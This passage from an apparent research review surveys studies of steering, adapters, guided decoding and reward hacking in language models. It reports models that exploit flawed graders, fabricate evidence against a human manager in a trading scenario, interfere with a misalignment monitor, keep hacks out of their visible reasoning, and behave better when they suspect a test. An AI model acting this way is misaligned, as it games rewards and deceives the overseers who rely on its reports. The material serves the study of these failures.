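| Llama-3.1-8B | 27.9% | 94.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 76.4% | 70.0% |

Tang and colleagues steered one layer, while Chen and Arditi steered every layer, which may explain part of the difference. Each figure also comes from a single run.

The vectors also changed untargeted behaviour. After training on the hallucination data, Qwen2.5-7B complied with 72.3% of a standard set of harmful requests. Applying the hallucination vector during training reduced this to 4.4%, although it reduced hallucination itself much less. On Llama, the sycophancy vector raised compliance from 8.2% to 11.9%. A vector named after one trait can evidently affect several, so a trainer who uses steering to teach a model one disposition may also teach it others.

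*Inoculation Adapters*, by Riché, Warncke and others, replaces the vector with a small set of added weights called an adapter. The researchers first train an adapter on examples of the unwanted trait alone, then freeze it. With that adapter attached, they train a second one on data that contain both a wanted and an unwanted trait. They then remove the first adapter and use the model with only the second.

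One test involved an ability that Llama-3.1-70B lacked. The training answers were in French, with every word encoded by a letter-shifting cipher, and the researchers wanted the model to learn to answer in French but not to use the cipher. The model couldn't follow an instruction to use the cipher, so that instruction couldn't serve as an inoculation prompt. An adapter trained on the cipher worked instead. The final model answered in French and did not reliably learn the cipher, although every training answer was encoded.

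Averaged over nine such setups, the basic adapter suppressed the unwanted trait more than preventative steering did, but it also kept less of the wanted trait. The confidence intervals are wide, so the size of the difference is uncertain. A random adapter of the same magnitude did no better than no adapter, so disturbing the model during training isn't enough by itself. An adapter for an unrelated trait weakened both traits somewhat, perhaps because they had become partly conditional on the adapter's presence.

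Removing the adapter should also remove anything that could act as a cue. In three setups where prompts resembling the inoculation prompt brought the unwanted trait back, the researchers found no such cues with the basic adapter. In two of these setups, they also had Claude Sonnet 4.6 search for prompts that would bring out harmful behaviour, and the prompts it found did not significantly raise misbehaviour above the untrained model's level. More elaborate versions, in which the model learns when to use the adapter, retained more of the wanted trait but left more cues.

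### Whether dropping the aid decides the outcome

These results suggest that a model keeps the disposition an aid produced if the trainer removes the aid before the update, but not if the aid stays on during the update. VSPO fits the first case, and preventative steering and adapters fit the second. But the two groups of studies differ in more than when the aid is removed, and the gap formula used earlier for inoculation shows why those other differences matter.

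Suppose a model shows a trait at level 20 and a vector raises it to 50. If the update simply imitates the training responses, the change depends on the gap between the level in those responses and the level the model already shows during the update:

| Training responses | Push during the update | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own, written with the push (50) | Off (20) | +30 |
| The model's own, written with the push (50) | On (50) | 0 |
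| The model's own, written without the push (20) | On (50) | −30 |
| Examples full of the trait (90) | On (50) | +40, compared with +70 if the push is off |

VSPO corresponds to the first row, with a reward added. Chen and Arditi's test on self-written answers corresponds to the third row. Tang and colleagues' experiments correspond to the fourth, where the model still acquires much of the trait. The levels are invented, but the signs match the studies' results.

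The second row would test the rule because it differs from the first only in whether the push stays on, but none of these studies reports it. Preventative steering and adapter training take their responses from a fixed dataset instead of the steered model, so they change both the source of the responses and when the push is active.

VSPO also rewards the model for responses written under a stronger push, while the preventative methods use supervised training without a reward. Zhang and colleagues compare the trait's level after training with its level before, whereas a preventative method counts as a success if the trait ends up lower than it would after ordinary training on the same data. If ordinary training would raise a trait from 10% to 95%, and a method raises it only to 60%, the trait would count as absorbed by the first standard and suppressed by the second.

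The best evidence for the first half of the rule comes from work on subliminal learning. In Blank and colleagues' experiments, an unsteered student picked up a preference from numbers that a steered teacher had written. The training used no reward, so imitating steered responses can be enough to pass on a preference. But dropping the aid doesn't guarantee that the model absorbs the disposition. Zeng and colleagues dropped theirs and saw gains from vectors pointing in opposite directions, and on MMLU-Pro the model that sampled with a style instruction hardly changed its style.

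A fair test would use the same steering vector, reward and problems in every run, sample with steering on each time, and vary only whether steering stays on during the update. The reward should not depend on the trait, because otherwise the trained model could learn the trait from the reward alone.

### Guided decoding

Guided decoding raises the same question in a sharper form, because it can make some tokens impossible. The probabilities of the allowed tokens are scaled up to sum to 1:

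guided probability = p(token) / sum of p over the allowed tokens

If the grammar allows only a bracket, and the model gives the bracket a probability of 1%, guided decoding raises that probability to 100%. An update that uses the model's own probability can raise the 1%, but an update that uses the guided probability can't teach the model to write the bracket, because the guided probability is 100% whatever the weights are.

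Filtering one token at a time also produces different samples from generating complete answers and keeping the valid ones. Suppose the grammar allows an answer to start with "real" or "major", which the model picks 60% and 40% of the time, and that the model's continuation is valid 1% of the time after "real" and 90% after "major". Without the filter, about 98% of the model's valid answers would start with "major" (0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, compared with 0.6 × 0.01 = 0.006 for "real"). Guided decoding still picks "real" 60% of the time, then forces a continuation to which the model assigns low probability. Valid samples can therefore be poor evidence of what the model would do without the filter.

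*GrammarRL* trains on samples of this kind. A grammar restricts every response, but the update uses the model's own, unrestricted probabilities. A frozen copy of the model calculates both parts of the reward: how probable the output is given the input, and how well the input can be reconstructed from the output. On translation into written sign language, document classification and labelling names, trained Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters scored on average 9.8 points higher than the untrained models under the same grammar.

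These tests kept the grammar on, so they don't show whether the models learned to obey it unaided. There is reason to doubt that they did, because every response in a group obeys the grammar and the method scores each one against the average of the others. The advantages therefore sum to zero, and the pushes towards obeying the grammar should roughly cancel. The model should mainly learn which valid outputs are better. It would be more likely to learn to produce valid outputs unaided if each group also contained unrestricted responses that broke the rules and scored badly.

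Evidence on what remains when a constraint is lifted is thin, and the clearest test involves game-playing agents, not language models. Huang and Ontañón (2020), in *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, trained agents to gather resources in a simple strategy game. Most of the possible commands are invalid at any moment, for instance because they address an empty square. A mask removed many of these from the agent's choices, both when it acted and when it was updated. The researchers then took the mask away and measured the agents' average scores:

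| Map size | With the mask | Mask removed after training |
|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 40.0 | 33.5 |
| 10 × 10 | 40.0 | 25.9 |
| 16 × 16 | 40.0 | 17.3 |
| 24 × 24 | 40.0 | 17.4 |

The agents kept some of their skill but relied heavily on the mask, especially on larger maps. On the largest map, they selected an invalid square about 150 times in a game of at most 200 steps. This was still far better than chance, because only about one square in 290 was valid.

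The agent depends on the mask because of how its scores are updated. Suppose four actions are equally likely, the third is invalid, and the agent takes the first and earns a reward of 1. An update that ignores the mask changes the four scores by +0.75, −0.25, −0.25 and −0.25. An update that includes it changes them by +0.67, −0.33, 0 and −0.33. Because the invalid action's score does not change, the agent never learns to avoid that action and will choose it once the mask is gone.

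Huang and Ontañón also trained agents with the mask applied when they acted but not during the update, as in VSPO. These agents scored at least 40 on the three smaller maps and 38.5 on the largest, where they took more than twice as long to learn the task. If the rule about dropped aids holds, they should also have coped better without the mask, but their reported scores come from play with the mask on, so the comparison that would settle the matter is missing here too.

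The arrangement works less well in harder tasks. *Gym-μRTS* (2021) found that keeping the mask in the update worked clearly better in the full version of the same game. *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2026) suggests a possible reason, based on agents trained with no mask. Because the network uses the same internal features in different situations, an update that makes an action less likely where it is invalid can also make it less likely in situations the agent has not yet visited, where it may be valid. Language models could face a similar problem with grammars, since a closing bracket that is forbidden at one point in a program is often required a few tokens later.

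## How the first route to reward hacking affects the model's wider character

Two language models can earn the same reward and still act differently elsewhere because they first reached the rewarded behaviour by different routes, as with the game-playing agents trained with and without a mask in the update. Studies of reward hacking come closest to a direct comparison. Researchers have led models to similar hacks using hints, invented documents, or only a well-chosen series of tasks, and then tested them for emergent misalignment.

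This work began with a study that Anthropic published in November 2025. According to later reports, Claude models that learned to hack in Anthropic's own coding environments went on to cooperate with malicious actors and sabotage safety work in unrelated tests. Claude reportedly seldom found the hacks by itself, so Anthropic supplied them in the prompt or through synthetic document fine-tuning.

### Hints, documents or both

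In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) of the UK's AI Security Institute repeated the experiment with open models. They trained two sizes of Olmo 3 and two of OpenAI's GPT-OSS on very hard programming problems. The program that checked the answers had three flaws, and exploiting any one earned full reward on every problem.

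On the first route, the prompt described the flaws and told the model not to use them. On the second, the model trained on about 70,000 invented articles, papers and blog posts about the hacks, and then on ordinary instructions. It then did reinforcement learning with no hints in the prompt. A configuration mistake created a third route, which combined the documents with the hints.

The misalignment score is based on four tests. Two consist of questions, some open-ended and some about topics such as oversight and autonomy. In the third, the model learns that its company is about to install a monitor that can detect misalignment, and it may try to interfere. In the fourth, the model is a trading assistant that will gain influence if one more human manager is caught breaking the rules, and it can fabricate the evidence.

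The reported scores equal the sum of the four rates divided by six. Anthropic had used six tests, and Golechha and colleagues dropped two that suited open models badly, so these apparently count as zero. One Olmo 7B run had rates of 2.5%, 5.5%, 4% and 65%, which add up to 77% and give a score of 12.8%. These are the scores they list for runs that learned to hack:

| Model | Hints | Documents | Both |
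|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B | 4.0%, 4.3% | 12.8%, 10.0% | 10.1%, 14.8% |
| Olmo 32B | 6.4% | 6.3%, 5.7% | 5.6% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 4.1% | Did not learn to hack | 2.3% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | None listed; minimal increase | Did not learn to hack | None listed; score fell |

The ranges are 4.0–6.4% with hints, 5.7–12.8% with documents and 2.3–14.8% with both. Documents look worse than hints only because of one model, Olmo 7B. It scored much higher after the documents, mainly because of the trading test, where it framed the colleague in 18% of attempts after training with hints alone and in 39–71% after training that included documents. Its average on the other three tests also rose, from 2–2.5% to 4–7%. Olmo 32B ended at about 6% by every route, though another of its runs, with a different style of hint, reached 8.6%.

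The documents alone significantly raised the misalignment scores of Olmo 32B and GPT-OSS 120B before any hacking, though Anthropic had seen no such rise in its own model. As a baseline, Golechha and colleagues ran the same reinforcement learning with the hacks disabled. The Olmo 32B models that had learned to hack from documents scored significantly higher than this baseline. The result for Olmo 7B is less clear, because its baseline also became more misaligned.

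Even the large difference in Olmo 7B may not come from the documents. The hint runs started from a version of Olmo that its developers had already trained to follow instructions. The document runs started from an earlier version, which Golechha and colleagues briefly trained to follow instructions themselves. They also changed two settings in the document runs to encourage exploration, because otherwise the models did not learn to hack. Adding hints to the document-trained Olmo 7B changed its score little, which suggests that the starting model mattered more than the prompt during reinforcement learning. A run with the same earlier version and the same instruction training, but no documents, would show how much the documents contributed.

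Hints also differ from documents in that changing the prompt removes them. Training on documents changes the weights, so the model still has what it learned from the documents when it is tested.

### The same training with and without documents

*Shallow Beliefs* comes closer to a controlled comparison, because it applies the same reinforcement learning to one model, Llama 3.3 70B, with and without a set of 56,000 documents. The prompt contains hints about the hacks in both cases. The documents present reward hacking as a helpful way for developers to find and fix flaws, in the hope that a model that believes this will stay well behaved after learning to hack.

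The model seemed to adopt the belief. It spoke well of reward hacking, defended it in debate and approved of its own hacks more than the original model did. But after reinforcement learning it was more misaligned than a reward-hacking model trained without the documents. On a misalignment scale from 0 to 1, the four runs with documents scored between 0.37 and 0.55, and the five without them scored between 0.25 and 0.36. If the documents made no difference, all four runs with them would outscore the other five by chance about once in 126 times.

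One of the tests, a version of the monitoring scenario, distorts the comparison, because the documents alone raised the rate of misbehaviour on it from about 0 to about 0.9. Leaving it out gives these averages:

| | Before reinforcement learning | After learning to hack | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without documents | 0.265 | 0.298 | +0.033 |
| With documents | 0.298 | 0.432 | +0.134 |

The documents raised the starting score slightly and made the later increase four times as large. When the document-trained model went through reinforcement learning with the flaws fixed, its score reached only 0.334, so most of its increase came with the hacking. The document-trained models learned to hack sooner, but this didn't give them more practice that changed them, because both groups ended up hacking in nearly every attempt, and GRPO stops changing a model at that point.

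This is the best evidence that the route matters. Two groups of models went through the same reinforcement learning and learned the same rewarded behaviour, but their characters differed because of the documents they had been trained on beforehand. The result also shows that trying to choose a model's character in advance can backfire, since the documents had the opposite of their intended effect.

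The researchers suspect that the documents strengthened a link between hacking and misalignment that the model had already learned in its original training. To test a link it had not learned, they wrote 19,000 other documents in which AI systems that hack also tend to judge actions by their consequences. A model trained on these gave significantly more consequentialist answers to ethical questions once it had learned to hack, whereas learning to hack without the documents made little difference. Documents can therefore determine which traits accompany a behaviour if the model has not already learned such an association, but they are much less reliable if it has.

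The result comes from one model, one environment and documents with an unusual message. Golechha and colleagues wrote documents that did not stress whether hacking is linked to misalignment. The spillway experiments also began with documents, but the researchers mainly measured the hacking itself.

### Hacks found without hints or documents

Models can also find hacks with much less help. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* (2026), Yudelson and Ivanov trained GPT-OSS-120B and Kimi K2.5 without telling them anything about the hacks. The only aid was a curriculum, a mix of tasks that the researchers chose and varied during training to keep the models exploring.

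The tasks were mostly software engineering, with many kinds of flaws. In one group of tasks, Yudelson and Ivanov had tried to prevent any single hack from working on every task, but both models found one that did. GPT-OSS often wrote something like "let's cheat" before hacking, while Kimi never announced that it was going to hack.

Hacking spread to tasks unlike those in training, including a chess game against a strong program. On a new task about speeding up calculations, GPT-OSS found a hack that the researchers had not foreseen. But the spread was uneven. The models often stopped after trying the first exploit they found, and they failed to exploit some environments that the researchers had expected to be easy. In a maze task where the file that defined the reward was accessible, the models rarely looked for it, but they gamed the reward when they did.

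Both models showed almost no broad misalignment. They gave misaligned answers to the standard open-ended questions about 1% of the time or less, and scored close to zero on Anthropic's six tests, except in the monitoring scenario, which Kimi sometimes failed both before and after training. An automated audit found no significant change in GPT-OSS after training. Yudelson and Ivanov conclude that the models learned a set of hacks and a mild inclination to use them, but did not acquire a malicious character or a strong general drive to earn reward.

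A later experiment qualifies the part about reward. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) measured how far a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader wants. They train one copy of the model on documents in which the grader prefers one style of code and another authority, such as the developer, prefers a different style. A second copy gets documents with the two preferences swapped. The grader gap is then

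share of code in the first style, when the grader prefers it − share of code in the first style, when the other authority prefers it

If the first copy uses the style in 93% of its programs and the second in 7%, the gap is 86 percentage points. A model that ignores both authorities has a gap of about zero.

They applied this to two reward hackers that Redwood Research, Greenblatt's employer, had trained from GPT-OSS-120B and Kimi K2.5. These are probably the models from Yudelson and Ivanov's study. The gap was 86 points for the GPT-OSS reward hacker and 33 for the original model. The gap changed far less for Kimi, which is consistent with its weaker hacking.

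GPT-OSS therefore does seem to have acquired a disposition, though tests for malice would miss it. The two findings are compatible because the documents stated plainly what the grader rewarded, whereas in the maze the model had to find out. Yudelson and Ivanov also saw their largest gains on tasks where the scoring was fairly obvious or the setting resembled training.

OpenAI's March 2026 report on "metagaming" describes a model with a similar character. OpenAI uses the term for reasoning about grading or monitoring that lies outside a task's scenario. Such reasoning became more common during part of the reinforcement learning that produced o3, before any safety training. The model often took misaligned actions in tests, but its reasoning showed no sign of the villainous persona that researchers have found in emergent misalignment. It also gave no misaligned answers on two of Anthropic's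 tests. However, successful hacking was very rare during this part of training, so the report can't show what character a model would have if it hacked often. One of the researchers later added that the model often seemed to excuse its own misaligned actions, much as an inoculation prompt would.

### Why the hackers did not become broadly misaligned

Yudelson and Ivanov consider several explanations for why their results differ from Anthropic's. They think their choice of models, GPT-OSS and Kimi, is probably not the main one, because both became broadly misaligned when they fine-tuned them on insecure code, and because Golechha and colleagues found some misalignment in GPT-OSS.

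Golechha and colleagues found misalignment in the 20-billion-parameter version of the model. In the 120-billion-parameter version, which both studies used, misalignment increased minimally after hints and decreased after documents and hints together. So in reinforcement learning, the larger model's misalignment has stayed close to baseline or fallen by every route on which it learned to hack.

The fine-tuning on insecure code does not rule out this explanation either. A reader of the study suggested that training on someone else's responses may misalign a model whatever its initial character, while reinforcement learning uses the model's own responses and so depends more on that character. On this account, Claude may have become misaligned more readily because its character is more consistent across situations, so a change in one situation carries over to the rest. Another reader suspected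 that models already trained to reason at length are less susceptible. That would fit GPT-OSS and Kimi, but nobody has tested it in these environments.

Another explanation is the variety of hacks. A model that uses the same few hacks everywhere might come to see itself as a cheat, while one that needs many might learn each as a separate technique. Yudelson and Ivanov say they thought of this only after seeing the results, and they doubt their environments were more varied than Anthropic's. Golechha and colleagues expect the reverse. They think a model can easily memorize a few hacks, but more variety would force it to learn a general habit of seeking reward, which would be more likely to affect its character. No one has varied the number of hacks while holding the rest of the training fixed.

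The tasks may also have been too narrow, since nearly all of them involved software, and the models did hack more on software tasks than on others. But earlier studies produced broad misalignment from coding alone. These models' hacking also increased on tasks unrelated to code, so they had learned something more general than cheating at programming.

The reinforcement learning itself may have been too weak or badly tuned. Kimi was hard to train, and GPT-OSS began to produce random text in a small share of responses near the end of its run, so the researchers discarded that part of the run. Still, GPT-OSS learned to hack thoroughly. Yudelson and Ivanov used no KL penalty, which discourages a model from drifting from its starting point. This is unlikely to be the cause, because Golechha and colleagues saw more misalignment without the penalty than with it.

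The last explanation is that emergent misalignment needs the documents. They might teach the model to think of "reward hacking" as a single trait of bad AI systems. A model that learned to hack would then take on the rest of that character too, whereas a model that finds individual exploits by chance may never connect them. This fits the order of the results, with strong misalignment in Anthropic's study, some in the UK study and almost none here. But both earlier studies also found misalignment after hints alone, so documents can't be necessary. A hint could have a similar effect if it presents the exploits as forbidden tricks. The fourfold difference in *Shallow Beliefs* supports a weaker version, in which documents amplify an effect that can occur without them.

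Near-zero results may also be more common than published studies suggest. One reader of the study said that several private attempts to produce emergent misalignment by teaching models to hack had failed, and that nobody published them.

### Telling the model not to hack

If asking for a hack can protect a model's character, forbidding the hack might damage it, because a model that earns reward by breaking a rule could learn to break rules in general. All of Golechha and colleagues' hint runs included such a ban, which is another reason not to read their table as a clean comparison of hints with documents.

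Yudelson and Ivanov tried to produce misalignment this way. They took a model that already hacked and added a prompt telling it that hacking was evil and absolutely forbidden. The model obeyed for a while, so hacking and reward both dropped, but then both recovered. After about 50 more steps of training, its scores on the misalignment tests had hardly changed. Stronger wording, describing hacking as a clear sign of a broken and unsafe model, made no difference.

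This is a weak test of the idea. The model had learned to hack before the ban was introduced, so it had little left to learn while disobeying. Its reasoning also never mentioned the ban. If the model had stopped taking the prompt into account, it was repeating an old habit and had no reason to conclude that it was a model that defies its developers. A better test would have the ban in place from the first hack and use a model whose reasoning refers to the ban.

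Golechha and colleagues did vary the prompt from the start. They trained Olmo 7B six times, each time with a different prompt. The prompts forbade hacking, called it misaligned, allowed it, asked for it, were neutral, or did not mention it. The model learned to hack every time, soonest when asked to and latest when told not to. Misalignment rates on the monitoring and trading tests were highest with prompts that allowed or encouraged hacking, the opposite of what the idea predicts. With only one run for each prompt, this could be chance. The runs also used a KL penalty, which may have kept misalignment low in all of them.

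An experiment with supervised training found no effect either. The researcher who found that short inoculation prompts fail on realistic reward hacks also trained open models on those hacks under prompts that forbade them, to try to reproduce a rise in misalignment that Anthropic had reported in reinforcement learning. The models were no more misaligned than those trained with no added prompt. A prompt saying that only dangerously misaligned AI systems would hack seemed to reduce misalignment slightly, perhaps because the claim was implausible to the model.

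If the harm comes from reinforcing reasoning in which the model decides to cheat despite being told not to, a prompt that forbids hacking should matter only where such reasoning appears. This makes the supervised result less surprising, because the hacks in the dataset were written without that prompt.

### Learning exploits from examples

A developer can also teach hacking directly with demonstrations. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a set of about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit. EleutherAI first tried reinforcement learning on Qwen 3 models, but they were very slow to learn to hack, if they learned at all, unless the prompt asked them to look for exploits. It then switched to supervised training on 371 examples of 13 exploit types and tested the models on the other 13.

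| Model after training | New exploits found when asked | When not asked |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | About 35% | About 25% |
| Qwen 3 32B | About 35% | Under 5% |

Training on the same examples made both models better at finding exploits, but it made only GPT-OSS more inclined to use them unasked. When asked, the two models were equally good at finding exploits they had not trained on. When not asked, GPT-OSS used roughly seven-tenths as many exploits as when asked, and Qwen used at most about one-seventh as many.

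When comparing routes, it is easy to mistake a difference between models for a difference between aids. Testing demonstrations only on GPT-OSS would suggest that they instil a tendency to hack, while testing them only on Qwen would suggest that the model hacks only when asked to. EleutherAI suspects that Qwen's reluctance to hack also explains why it learned so slowly in reinforcement learning.

A tendency to hack that a model picks up in supervised training can grow during later reinforcement learning. In *Countdown-Code*, the hacking became extreme, even in weak models, and spread to new kinds of task. Neither project shows whether a model that learned hacks from demonstrations has a worse character than one that found the same hacks by exploring.

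### Differences in reasoning, training length and testing

The KL penalty affected both the amount of drift and whether the model's reasoning disclosed the hack. In a June 2026 follow-up, UK AISI trained Olmo 32B to hack in six runs, three with the penalty and three without. Without the penalty, the model's reasoning described the hack, but with it, the model usually reasoned as if it were solving the problem honestly and then hacked in its answer.

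The researchers think this happened because the hacks were simple enough to carry out without written reasoning, so describing them earned no extra reward, while the penalty pulled the reasoning back towards the starting model's honest problem-solving style. When they applied the penalty only to the answer, about half of the mismatch disappeared.

The models that reasoned openly about hacking were about three times as misaligned on the wider tests. The penalty can't fully explain this difference. In a further run, the researchers kept the penalty but slightly reduced the reward whenever the reasoning and the answer didn't match. The reasoning became honest about the hack, and misalignment was again significantly higher. So models with similar hacks differed in character depending on the reasoning they wrote before hacking. This resembles the perfect-labels experiment, where reasoning about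 the tests carried over even though the programs were honest.

Some of the misalignment tests examine the model's reasoning, and a model that has learned to keep its hacks out of its reasoning may keep other bad intentions out of it too. Golechha and colleagues raised this concern about their first study. Comparing only the models' actions in the tests, and ignoring the reasoning they write beforehand, would help to show whether the models differ in how misaligned they are or only in how much their reasoning reveals.

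The effect of longer training can also be mistaken for an effect of the route. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) tested models at many points during supervised fine-tuning and found that emergent misalignment appeared after the models had nearly finished learning the task. Stopping early eliminated it and kept 93% of the task performance on average. Supervised training keeps pushing a model towards its examples after it has learned them, whereas GRPO stops pushing once the model has learned the task. This may partly explain why insecure code misaligned Kimi and GPT-OSS when reinforcement learning did not. Consistent with this, misalignment in *Shallow Beliefs* stopped rising once the models hacked in nearly every attempt.

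Tests for misalignment may also be unreliable, because a model that has learned to look for what a grader wants may behave well whenever it suspects a test. Golechha and colleagues tried various opening instructions on a misaligned Olmo 32B. Telling the model it was being evaluated reduced misalignment more than telling it to act ethically, though the samples were small. Højmark and colleagues found a related effect in a version of o3 from late in training, whose honesty depended heavily on whether it believed the grader rewarded honesty. A reward hacker could therefore get a low misalignment score because reward hacking taught it to satisfy graders.

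Misalignment may also appear only in situations that resemble training, as *Conditional misalignment* found. After training on its own responses with an inoculation prompt, GPT-4.1 behaved well when given loose reminders of the prompt, but the exact prompt still produced misaligned answers about 12% of the time. The rate was 22% after training on another model's responses. A reader asked Yudelson and Ivanov whether they had looked for misalignment in coding tasks or under their training prompts. Their models hacked most in those settings, which the standard questions about character do not resemble.
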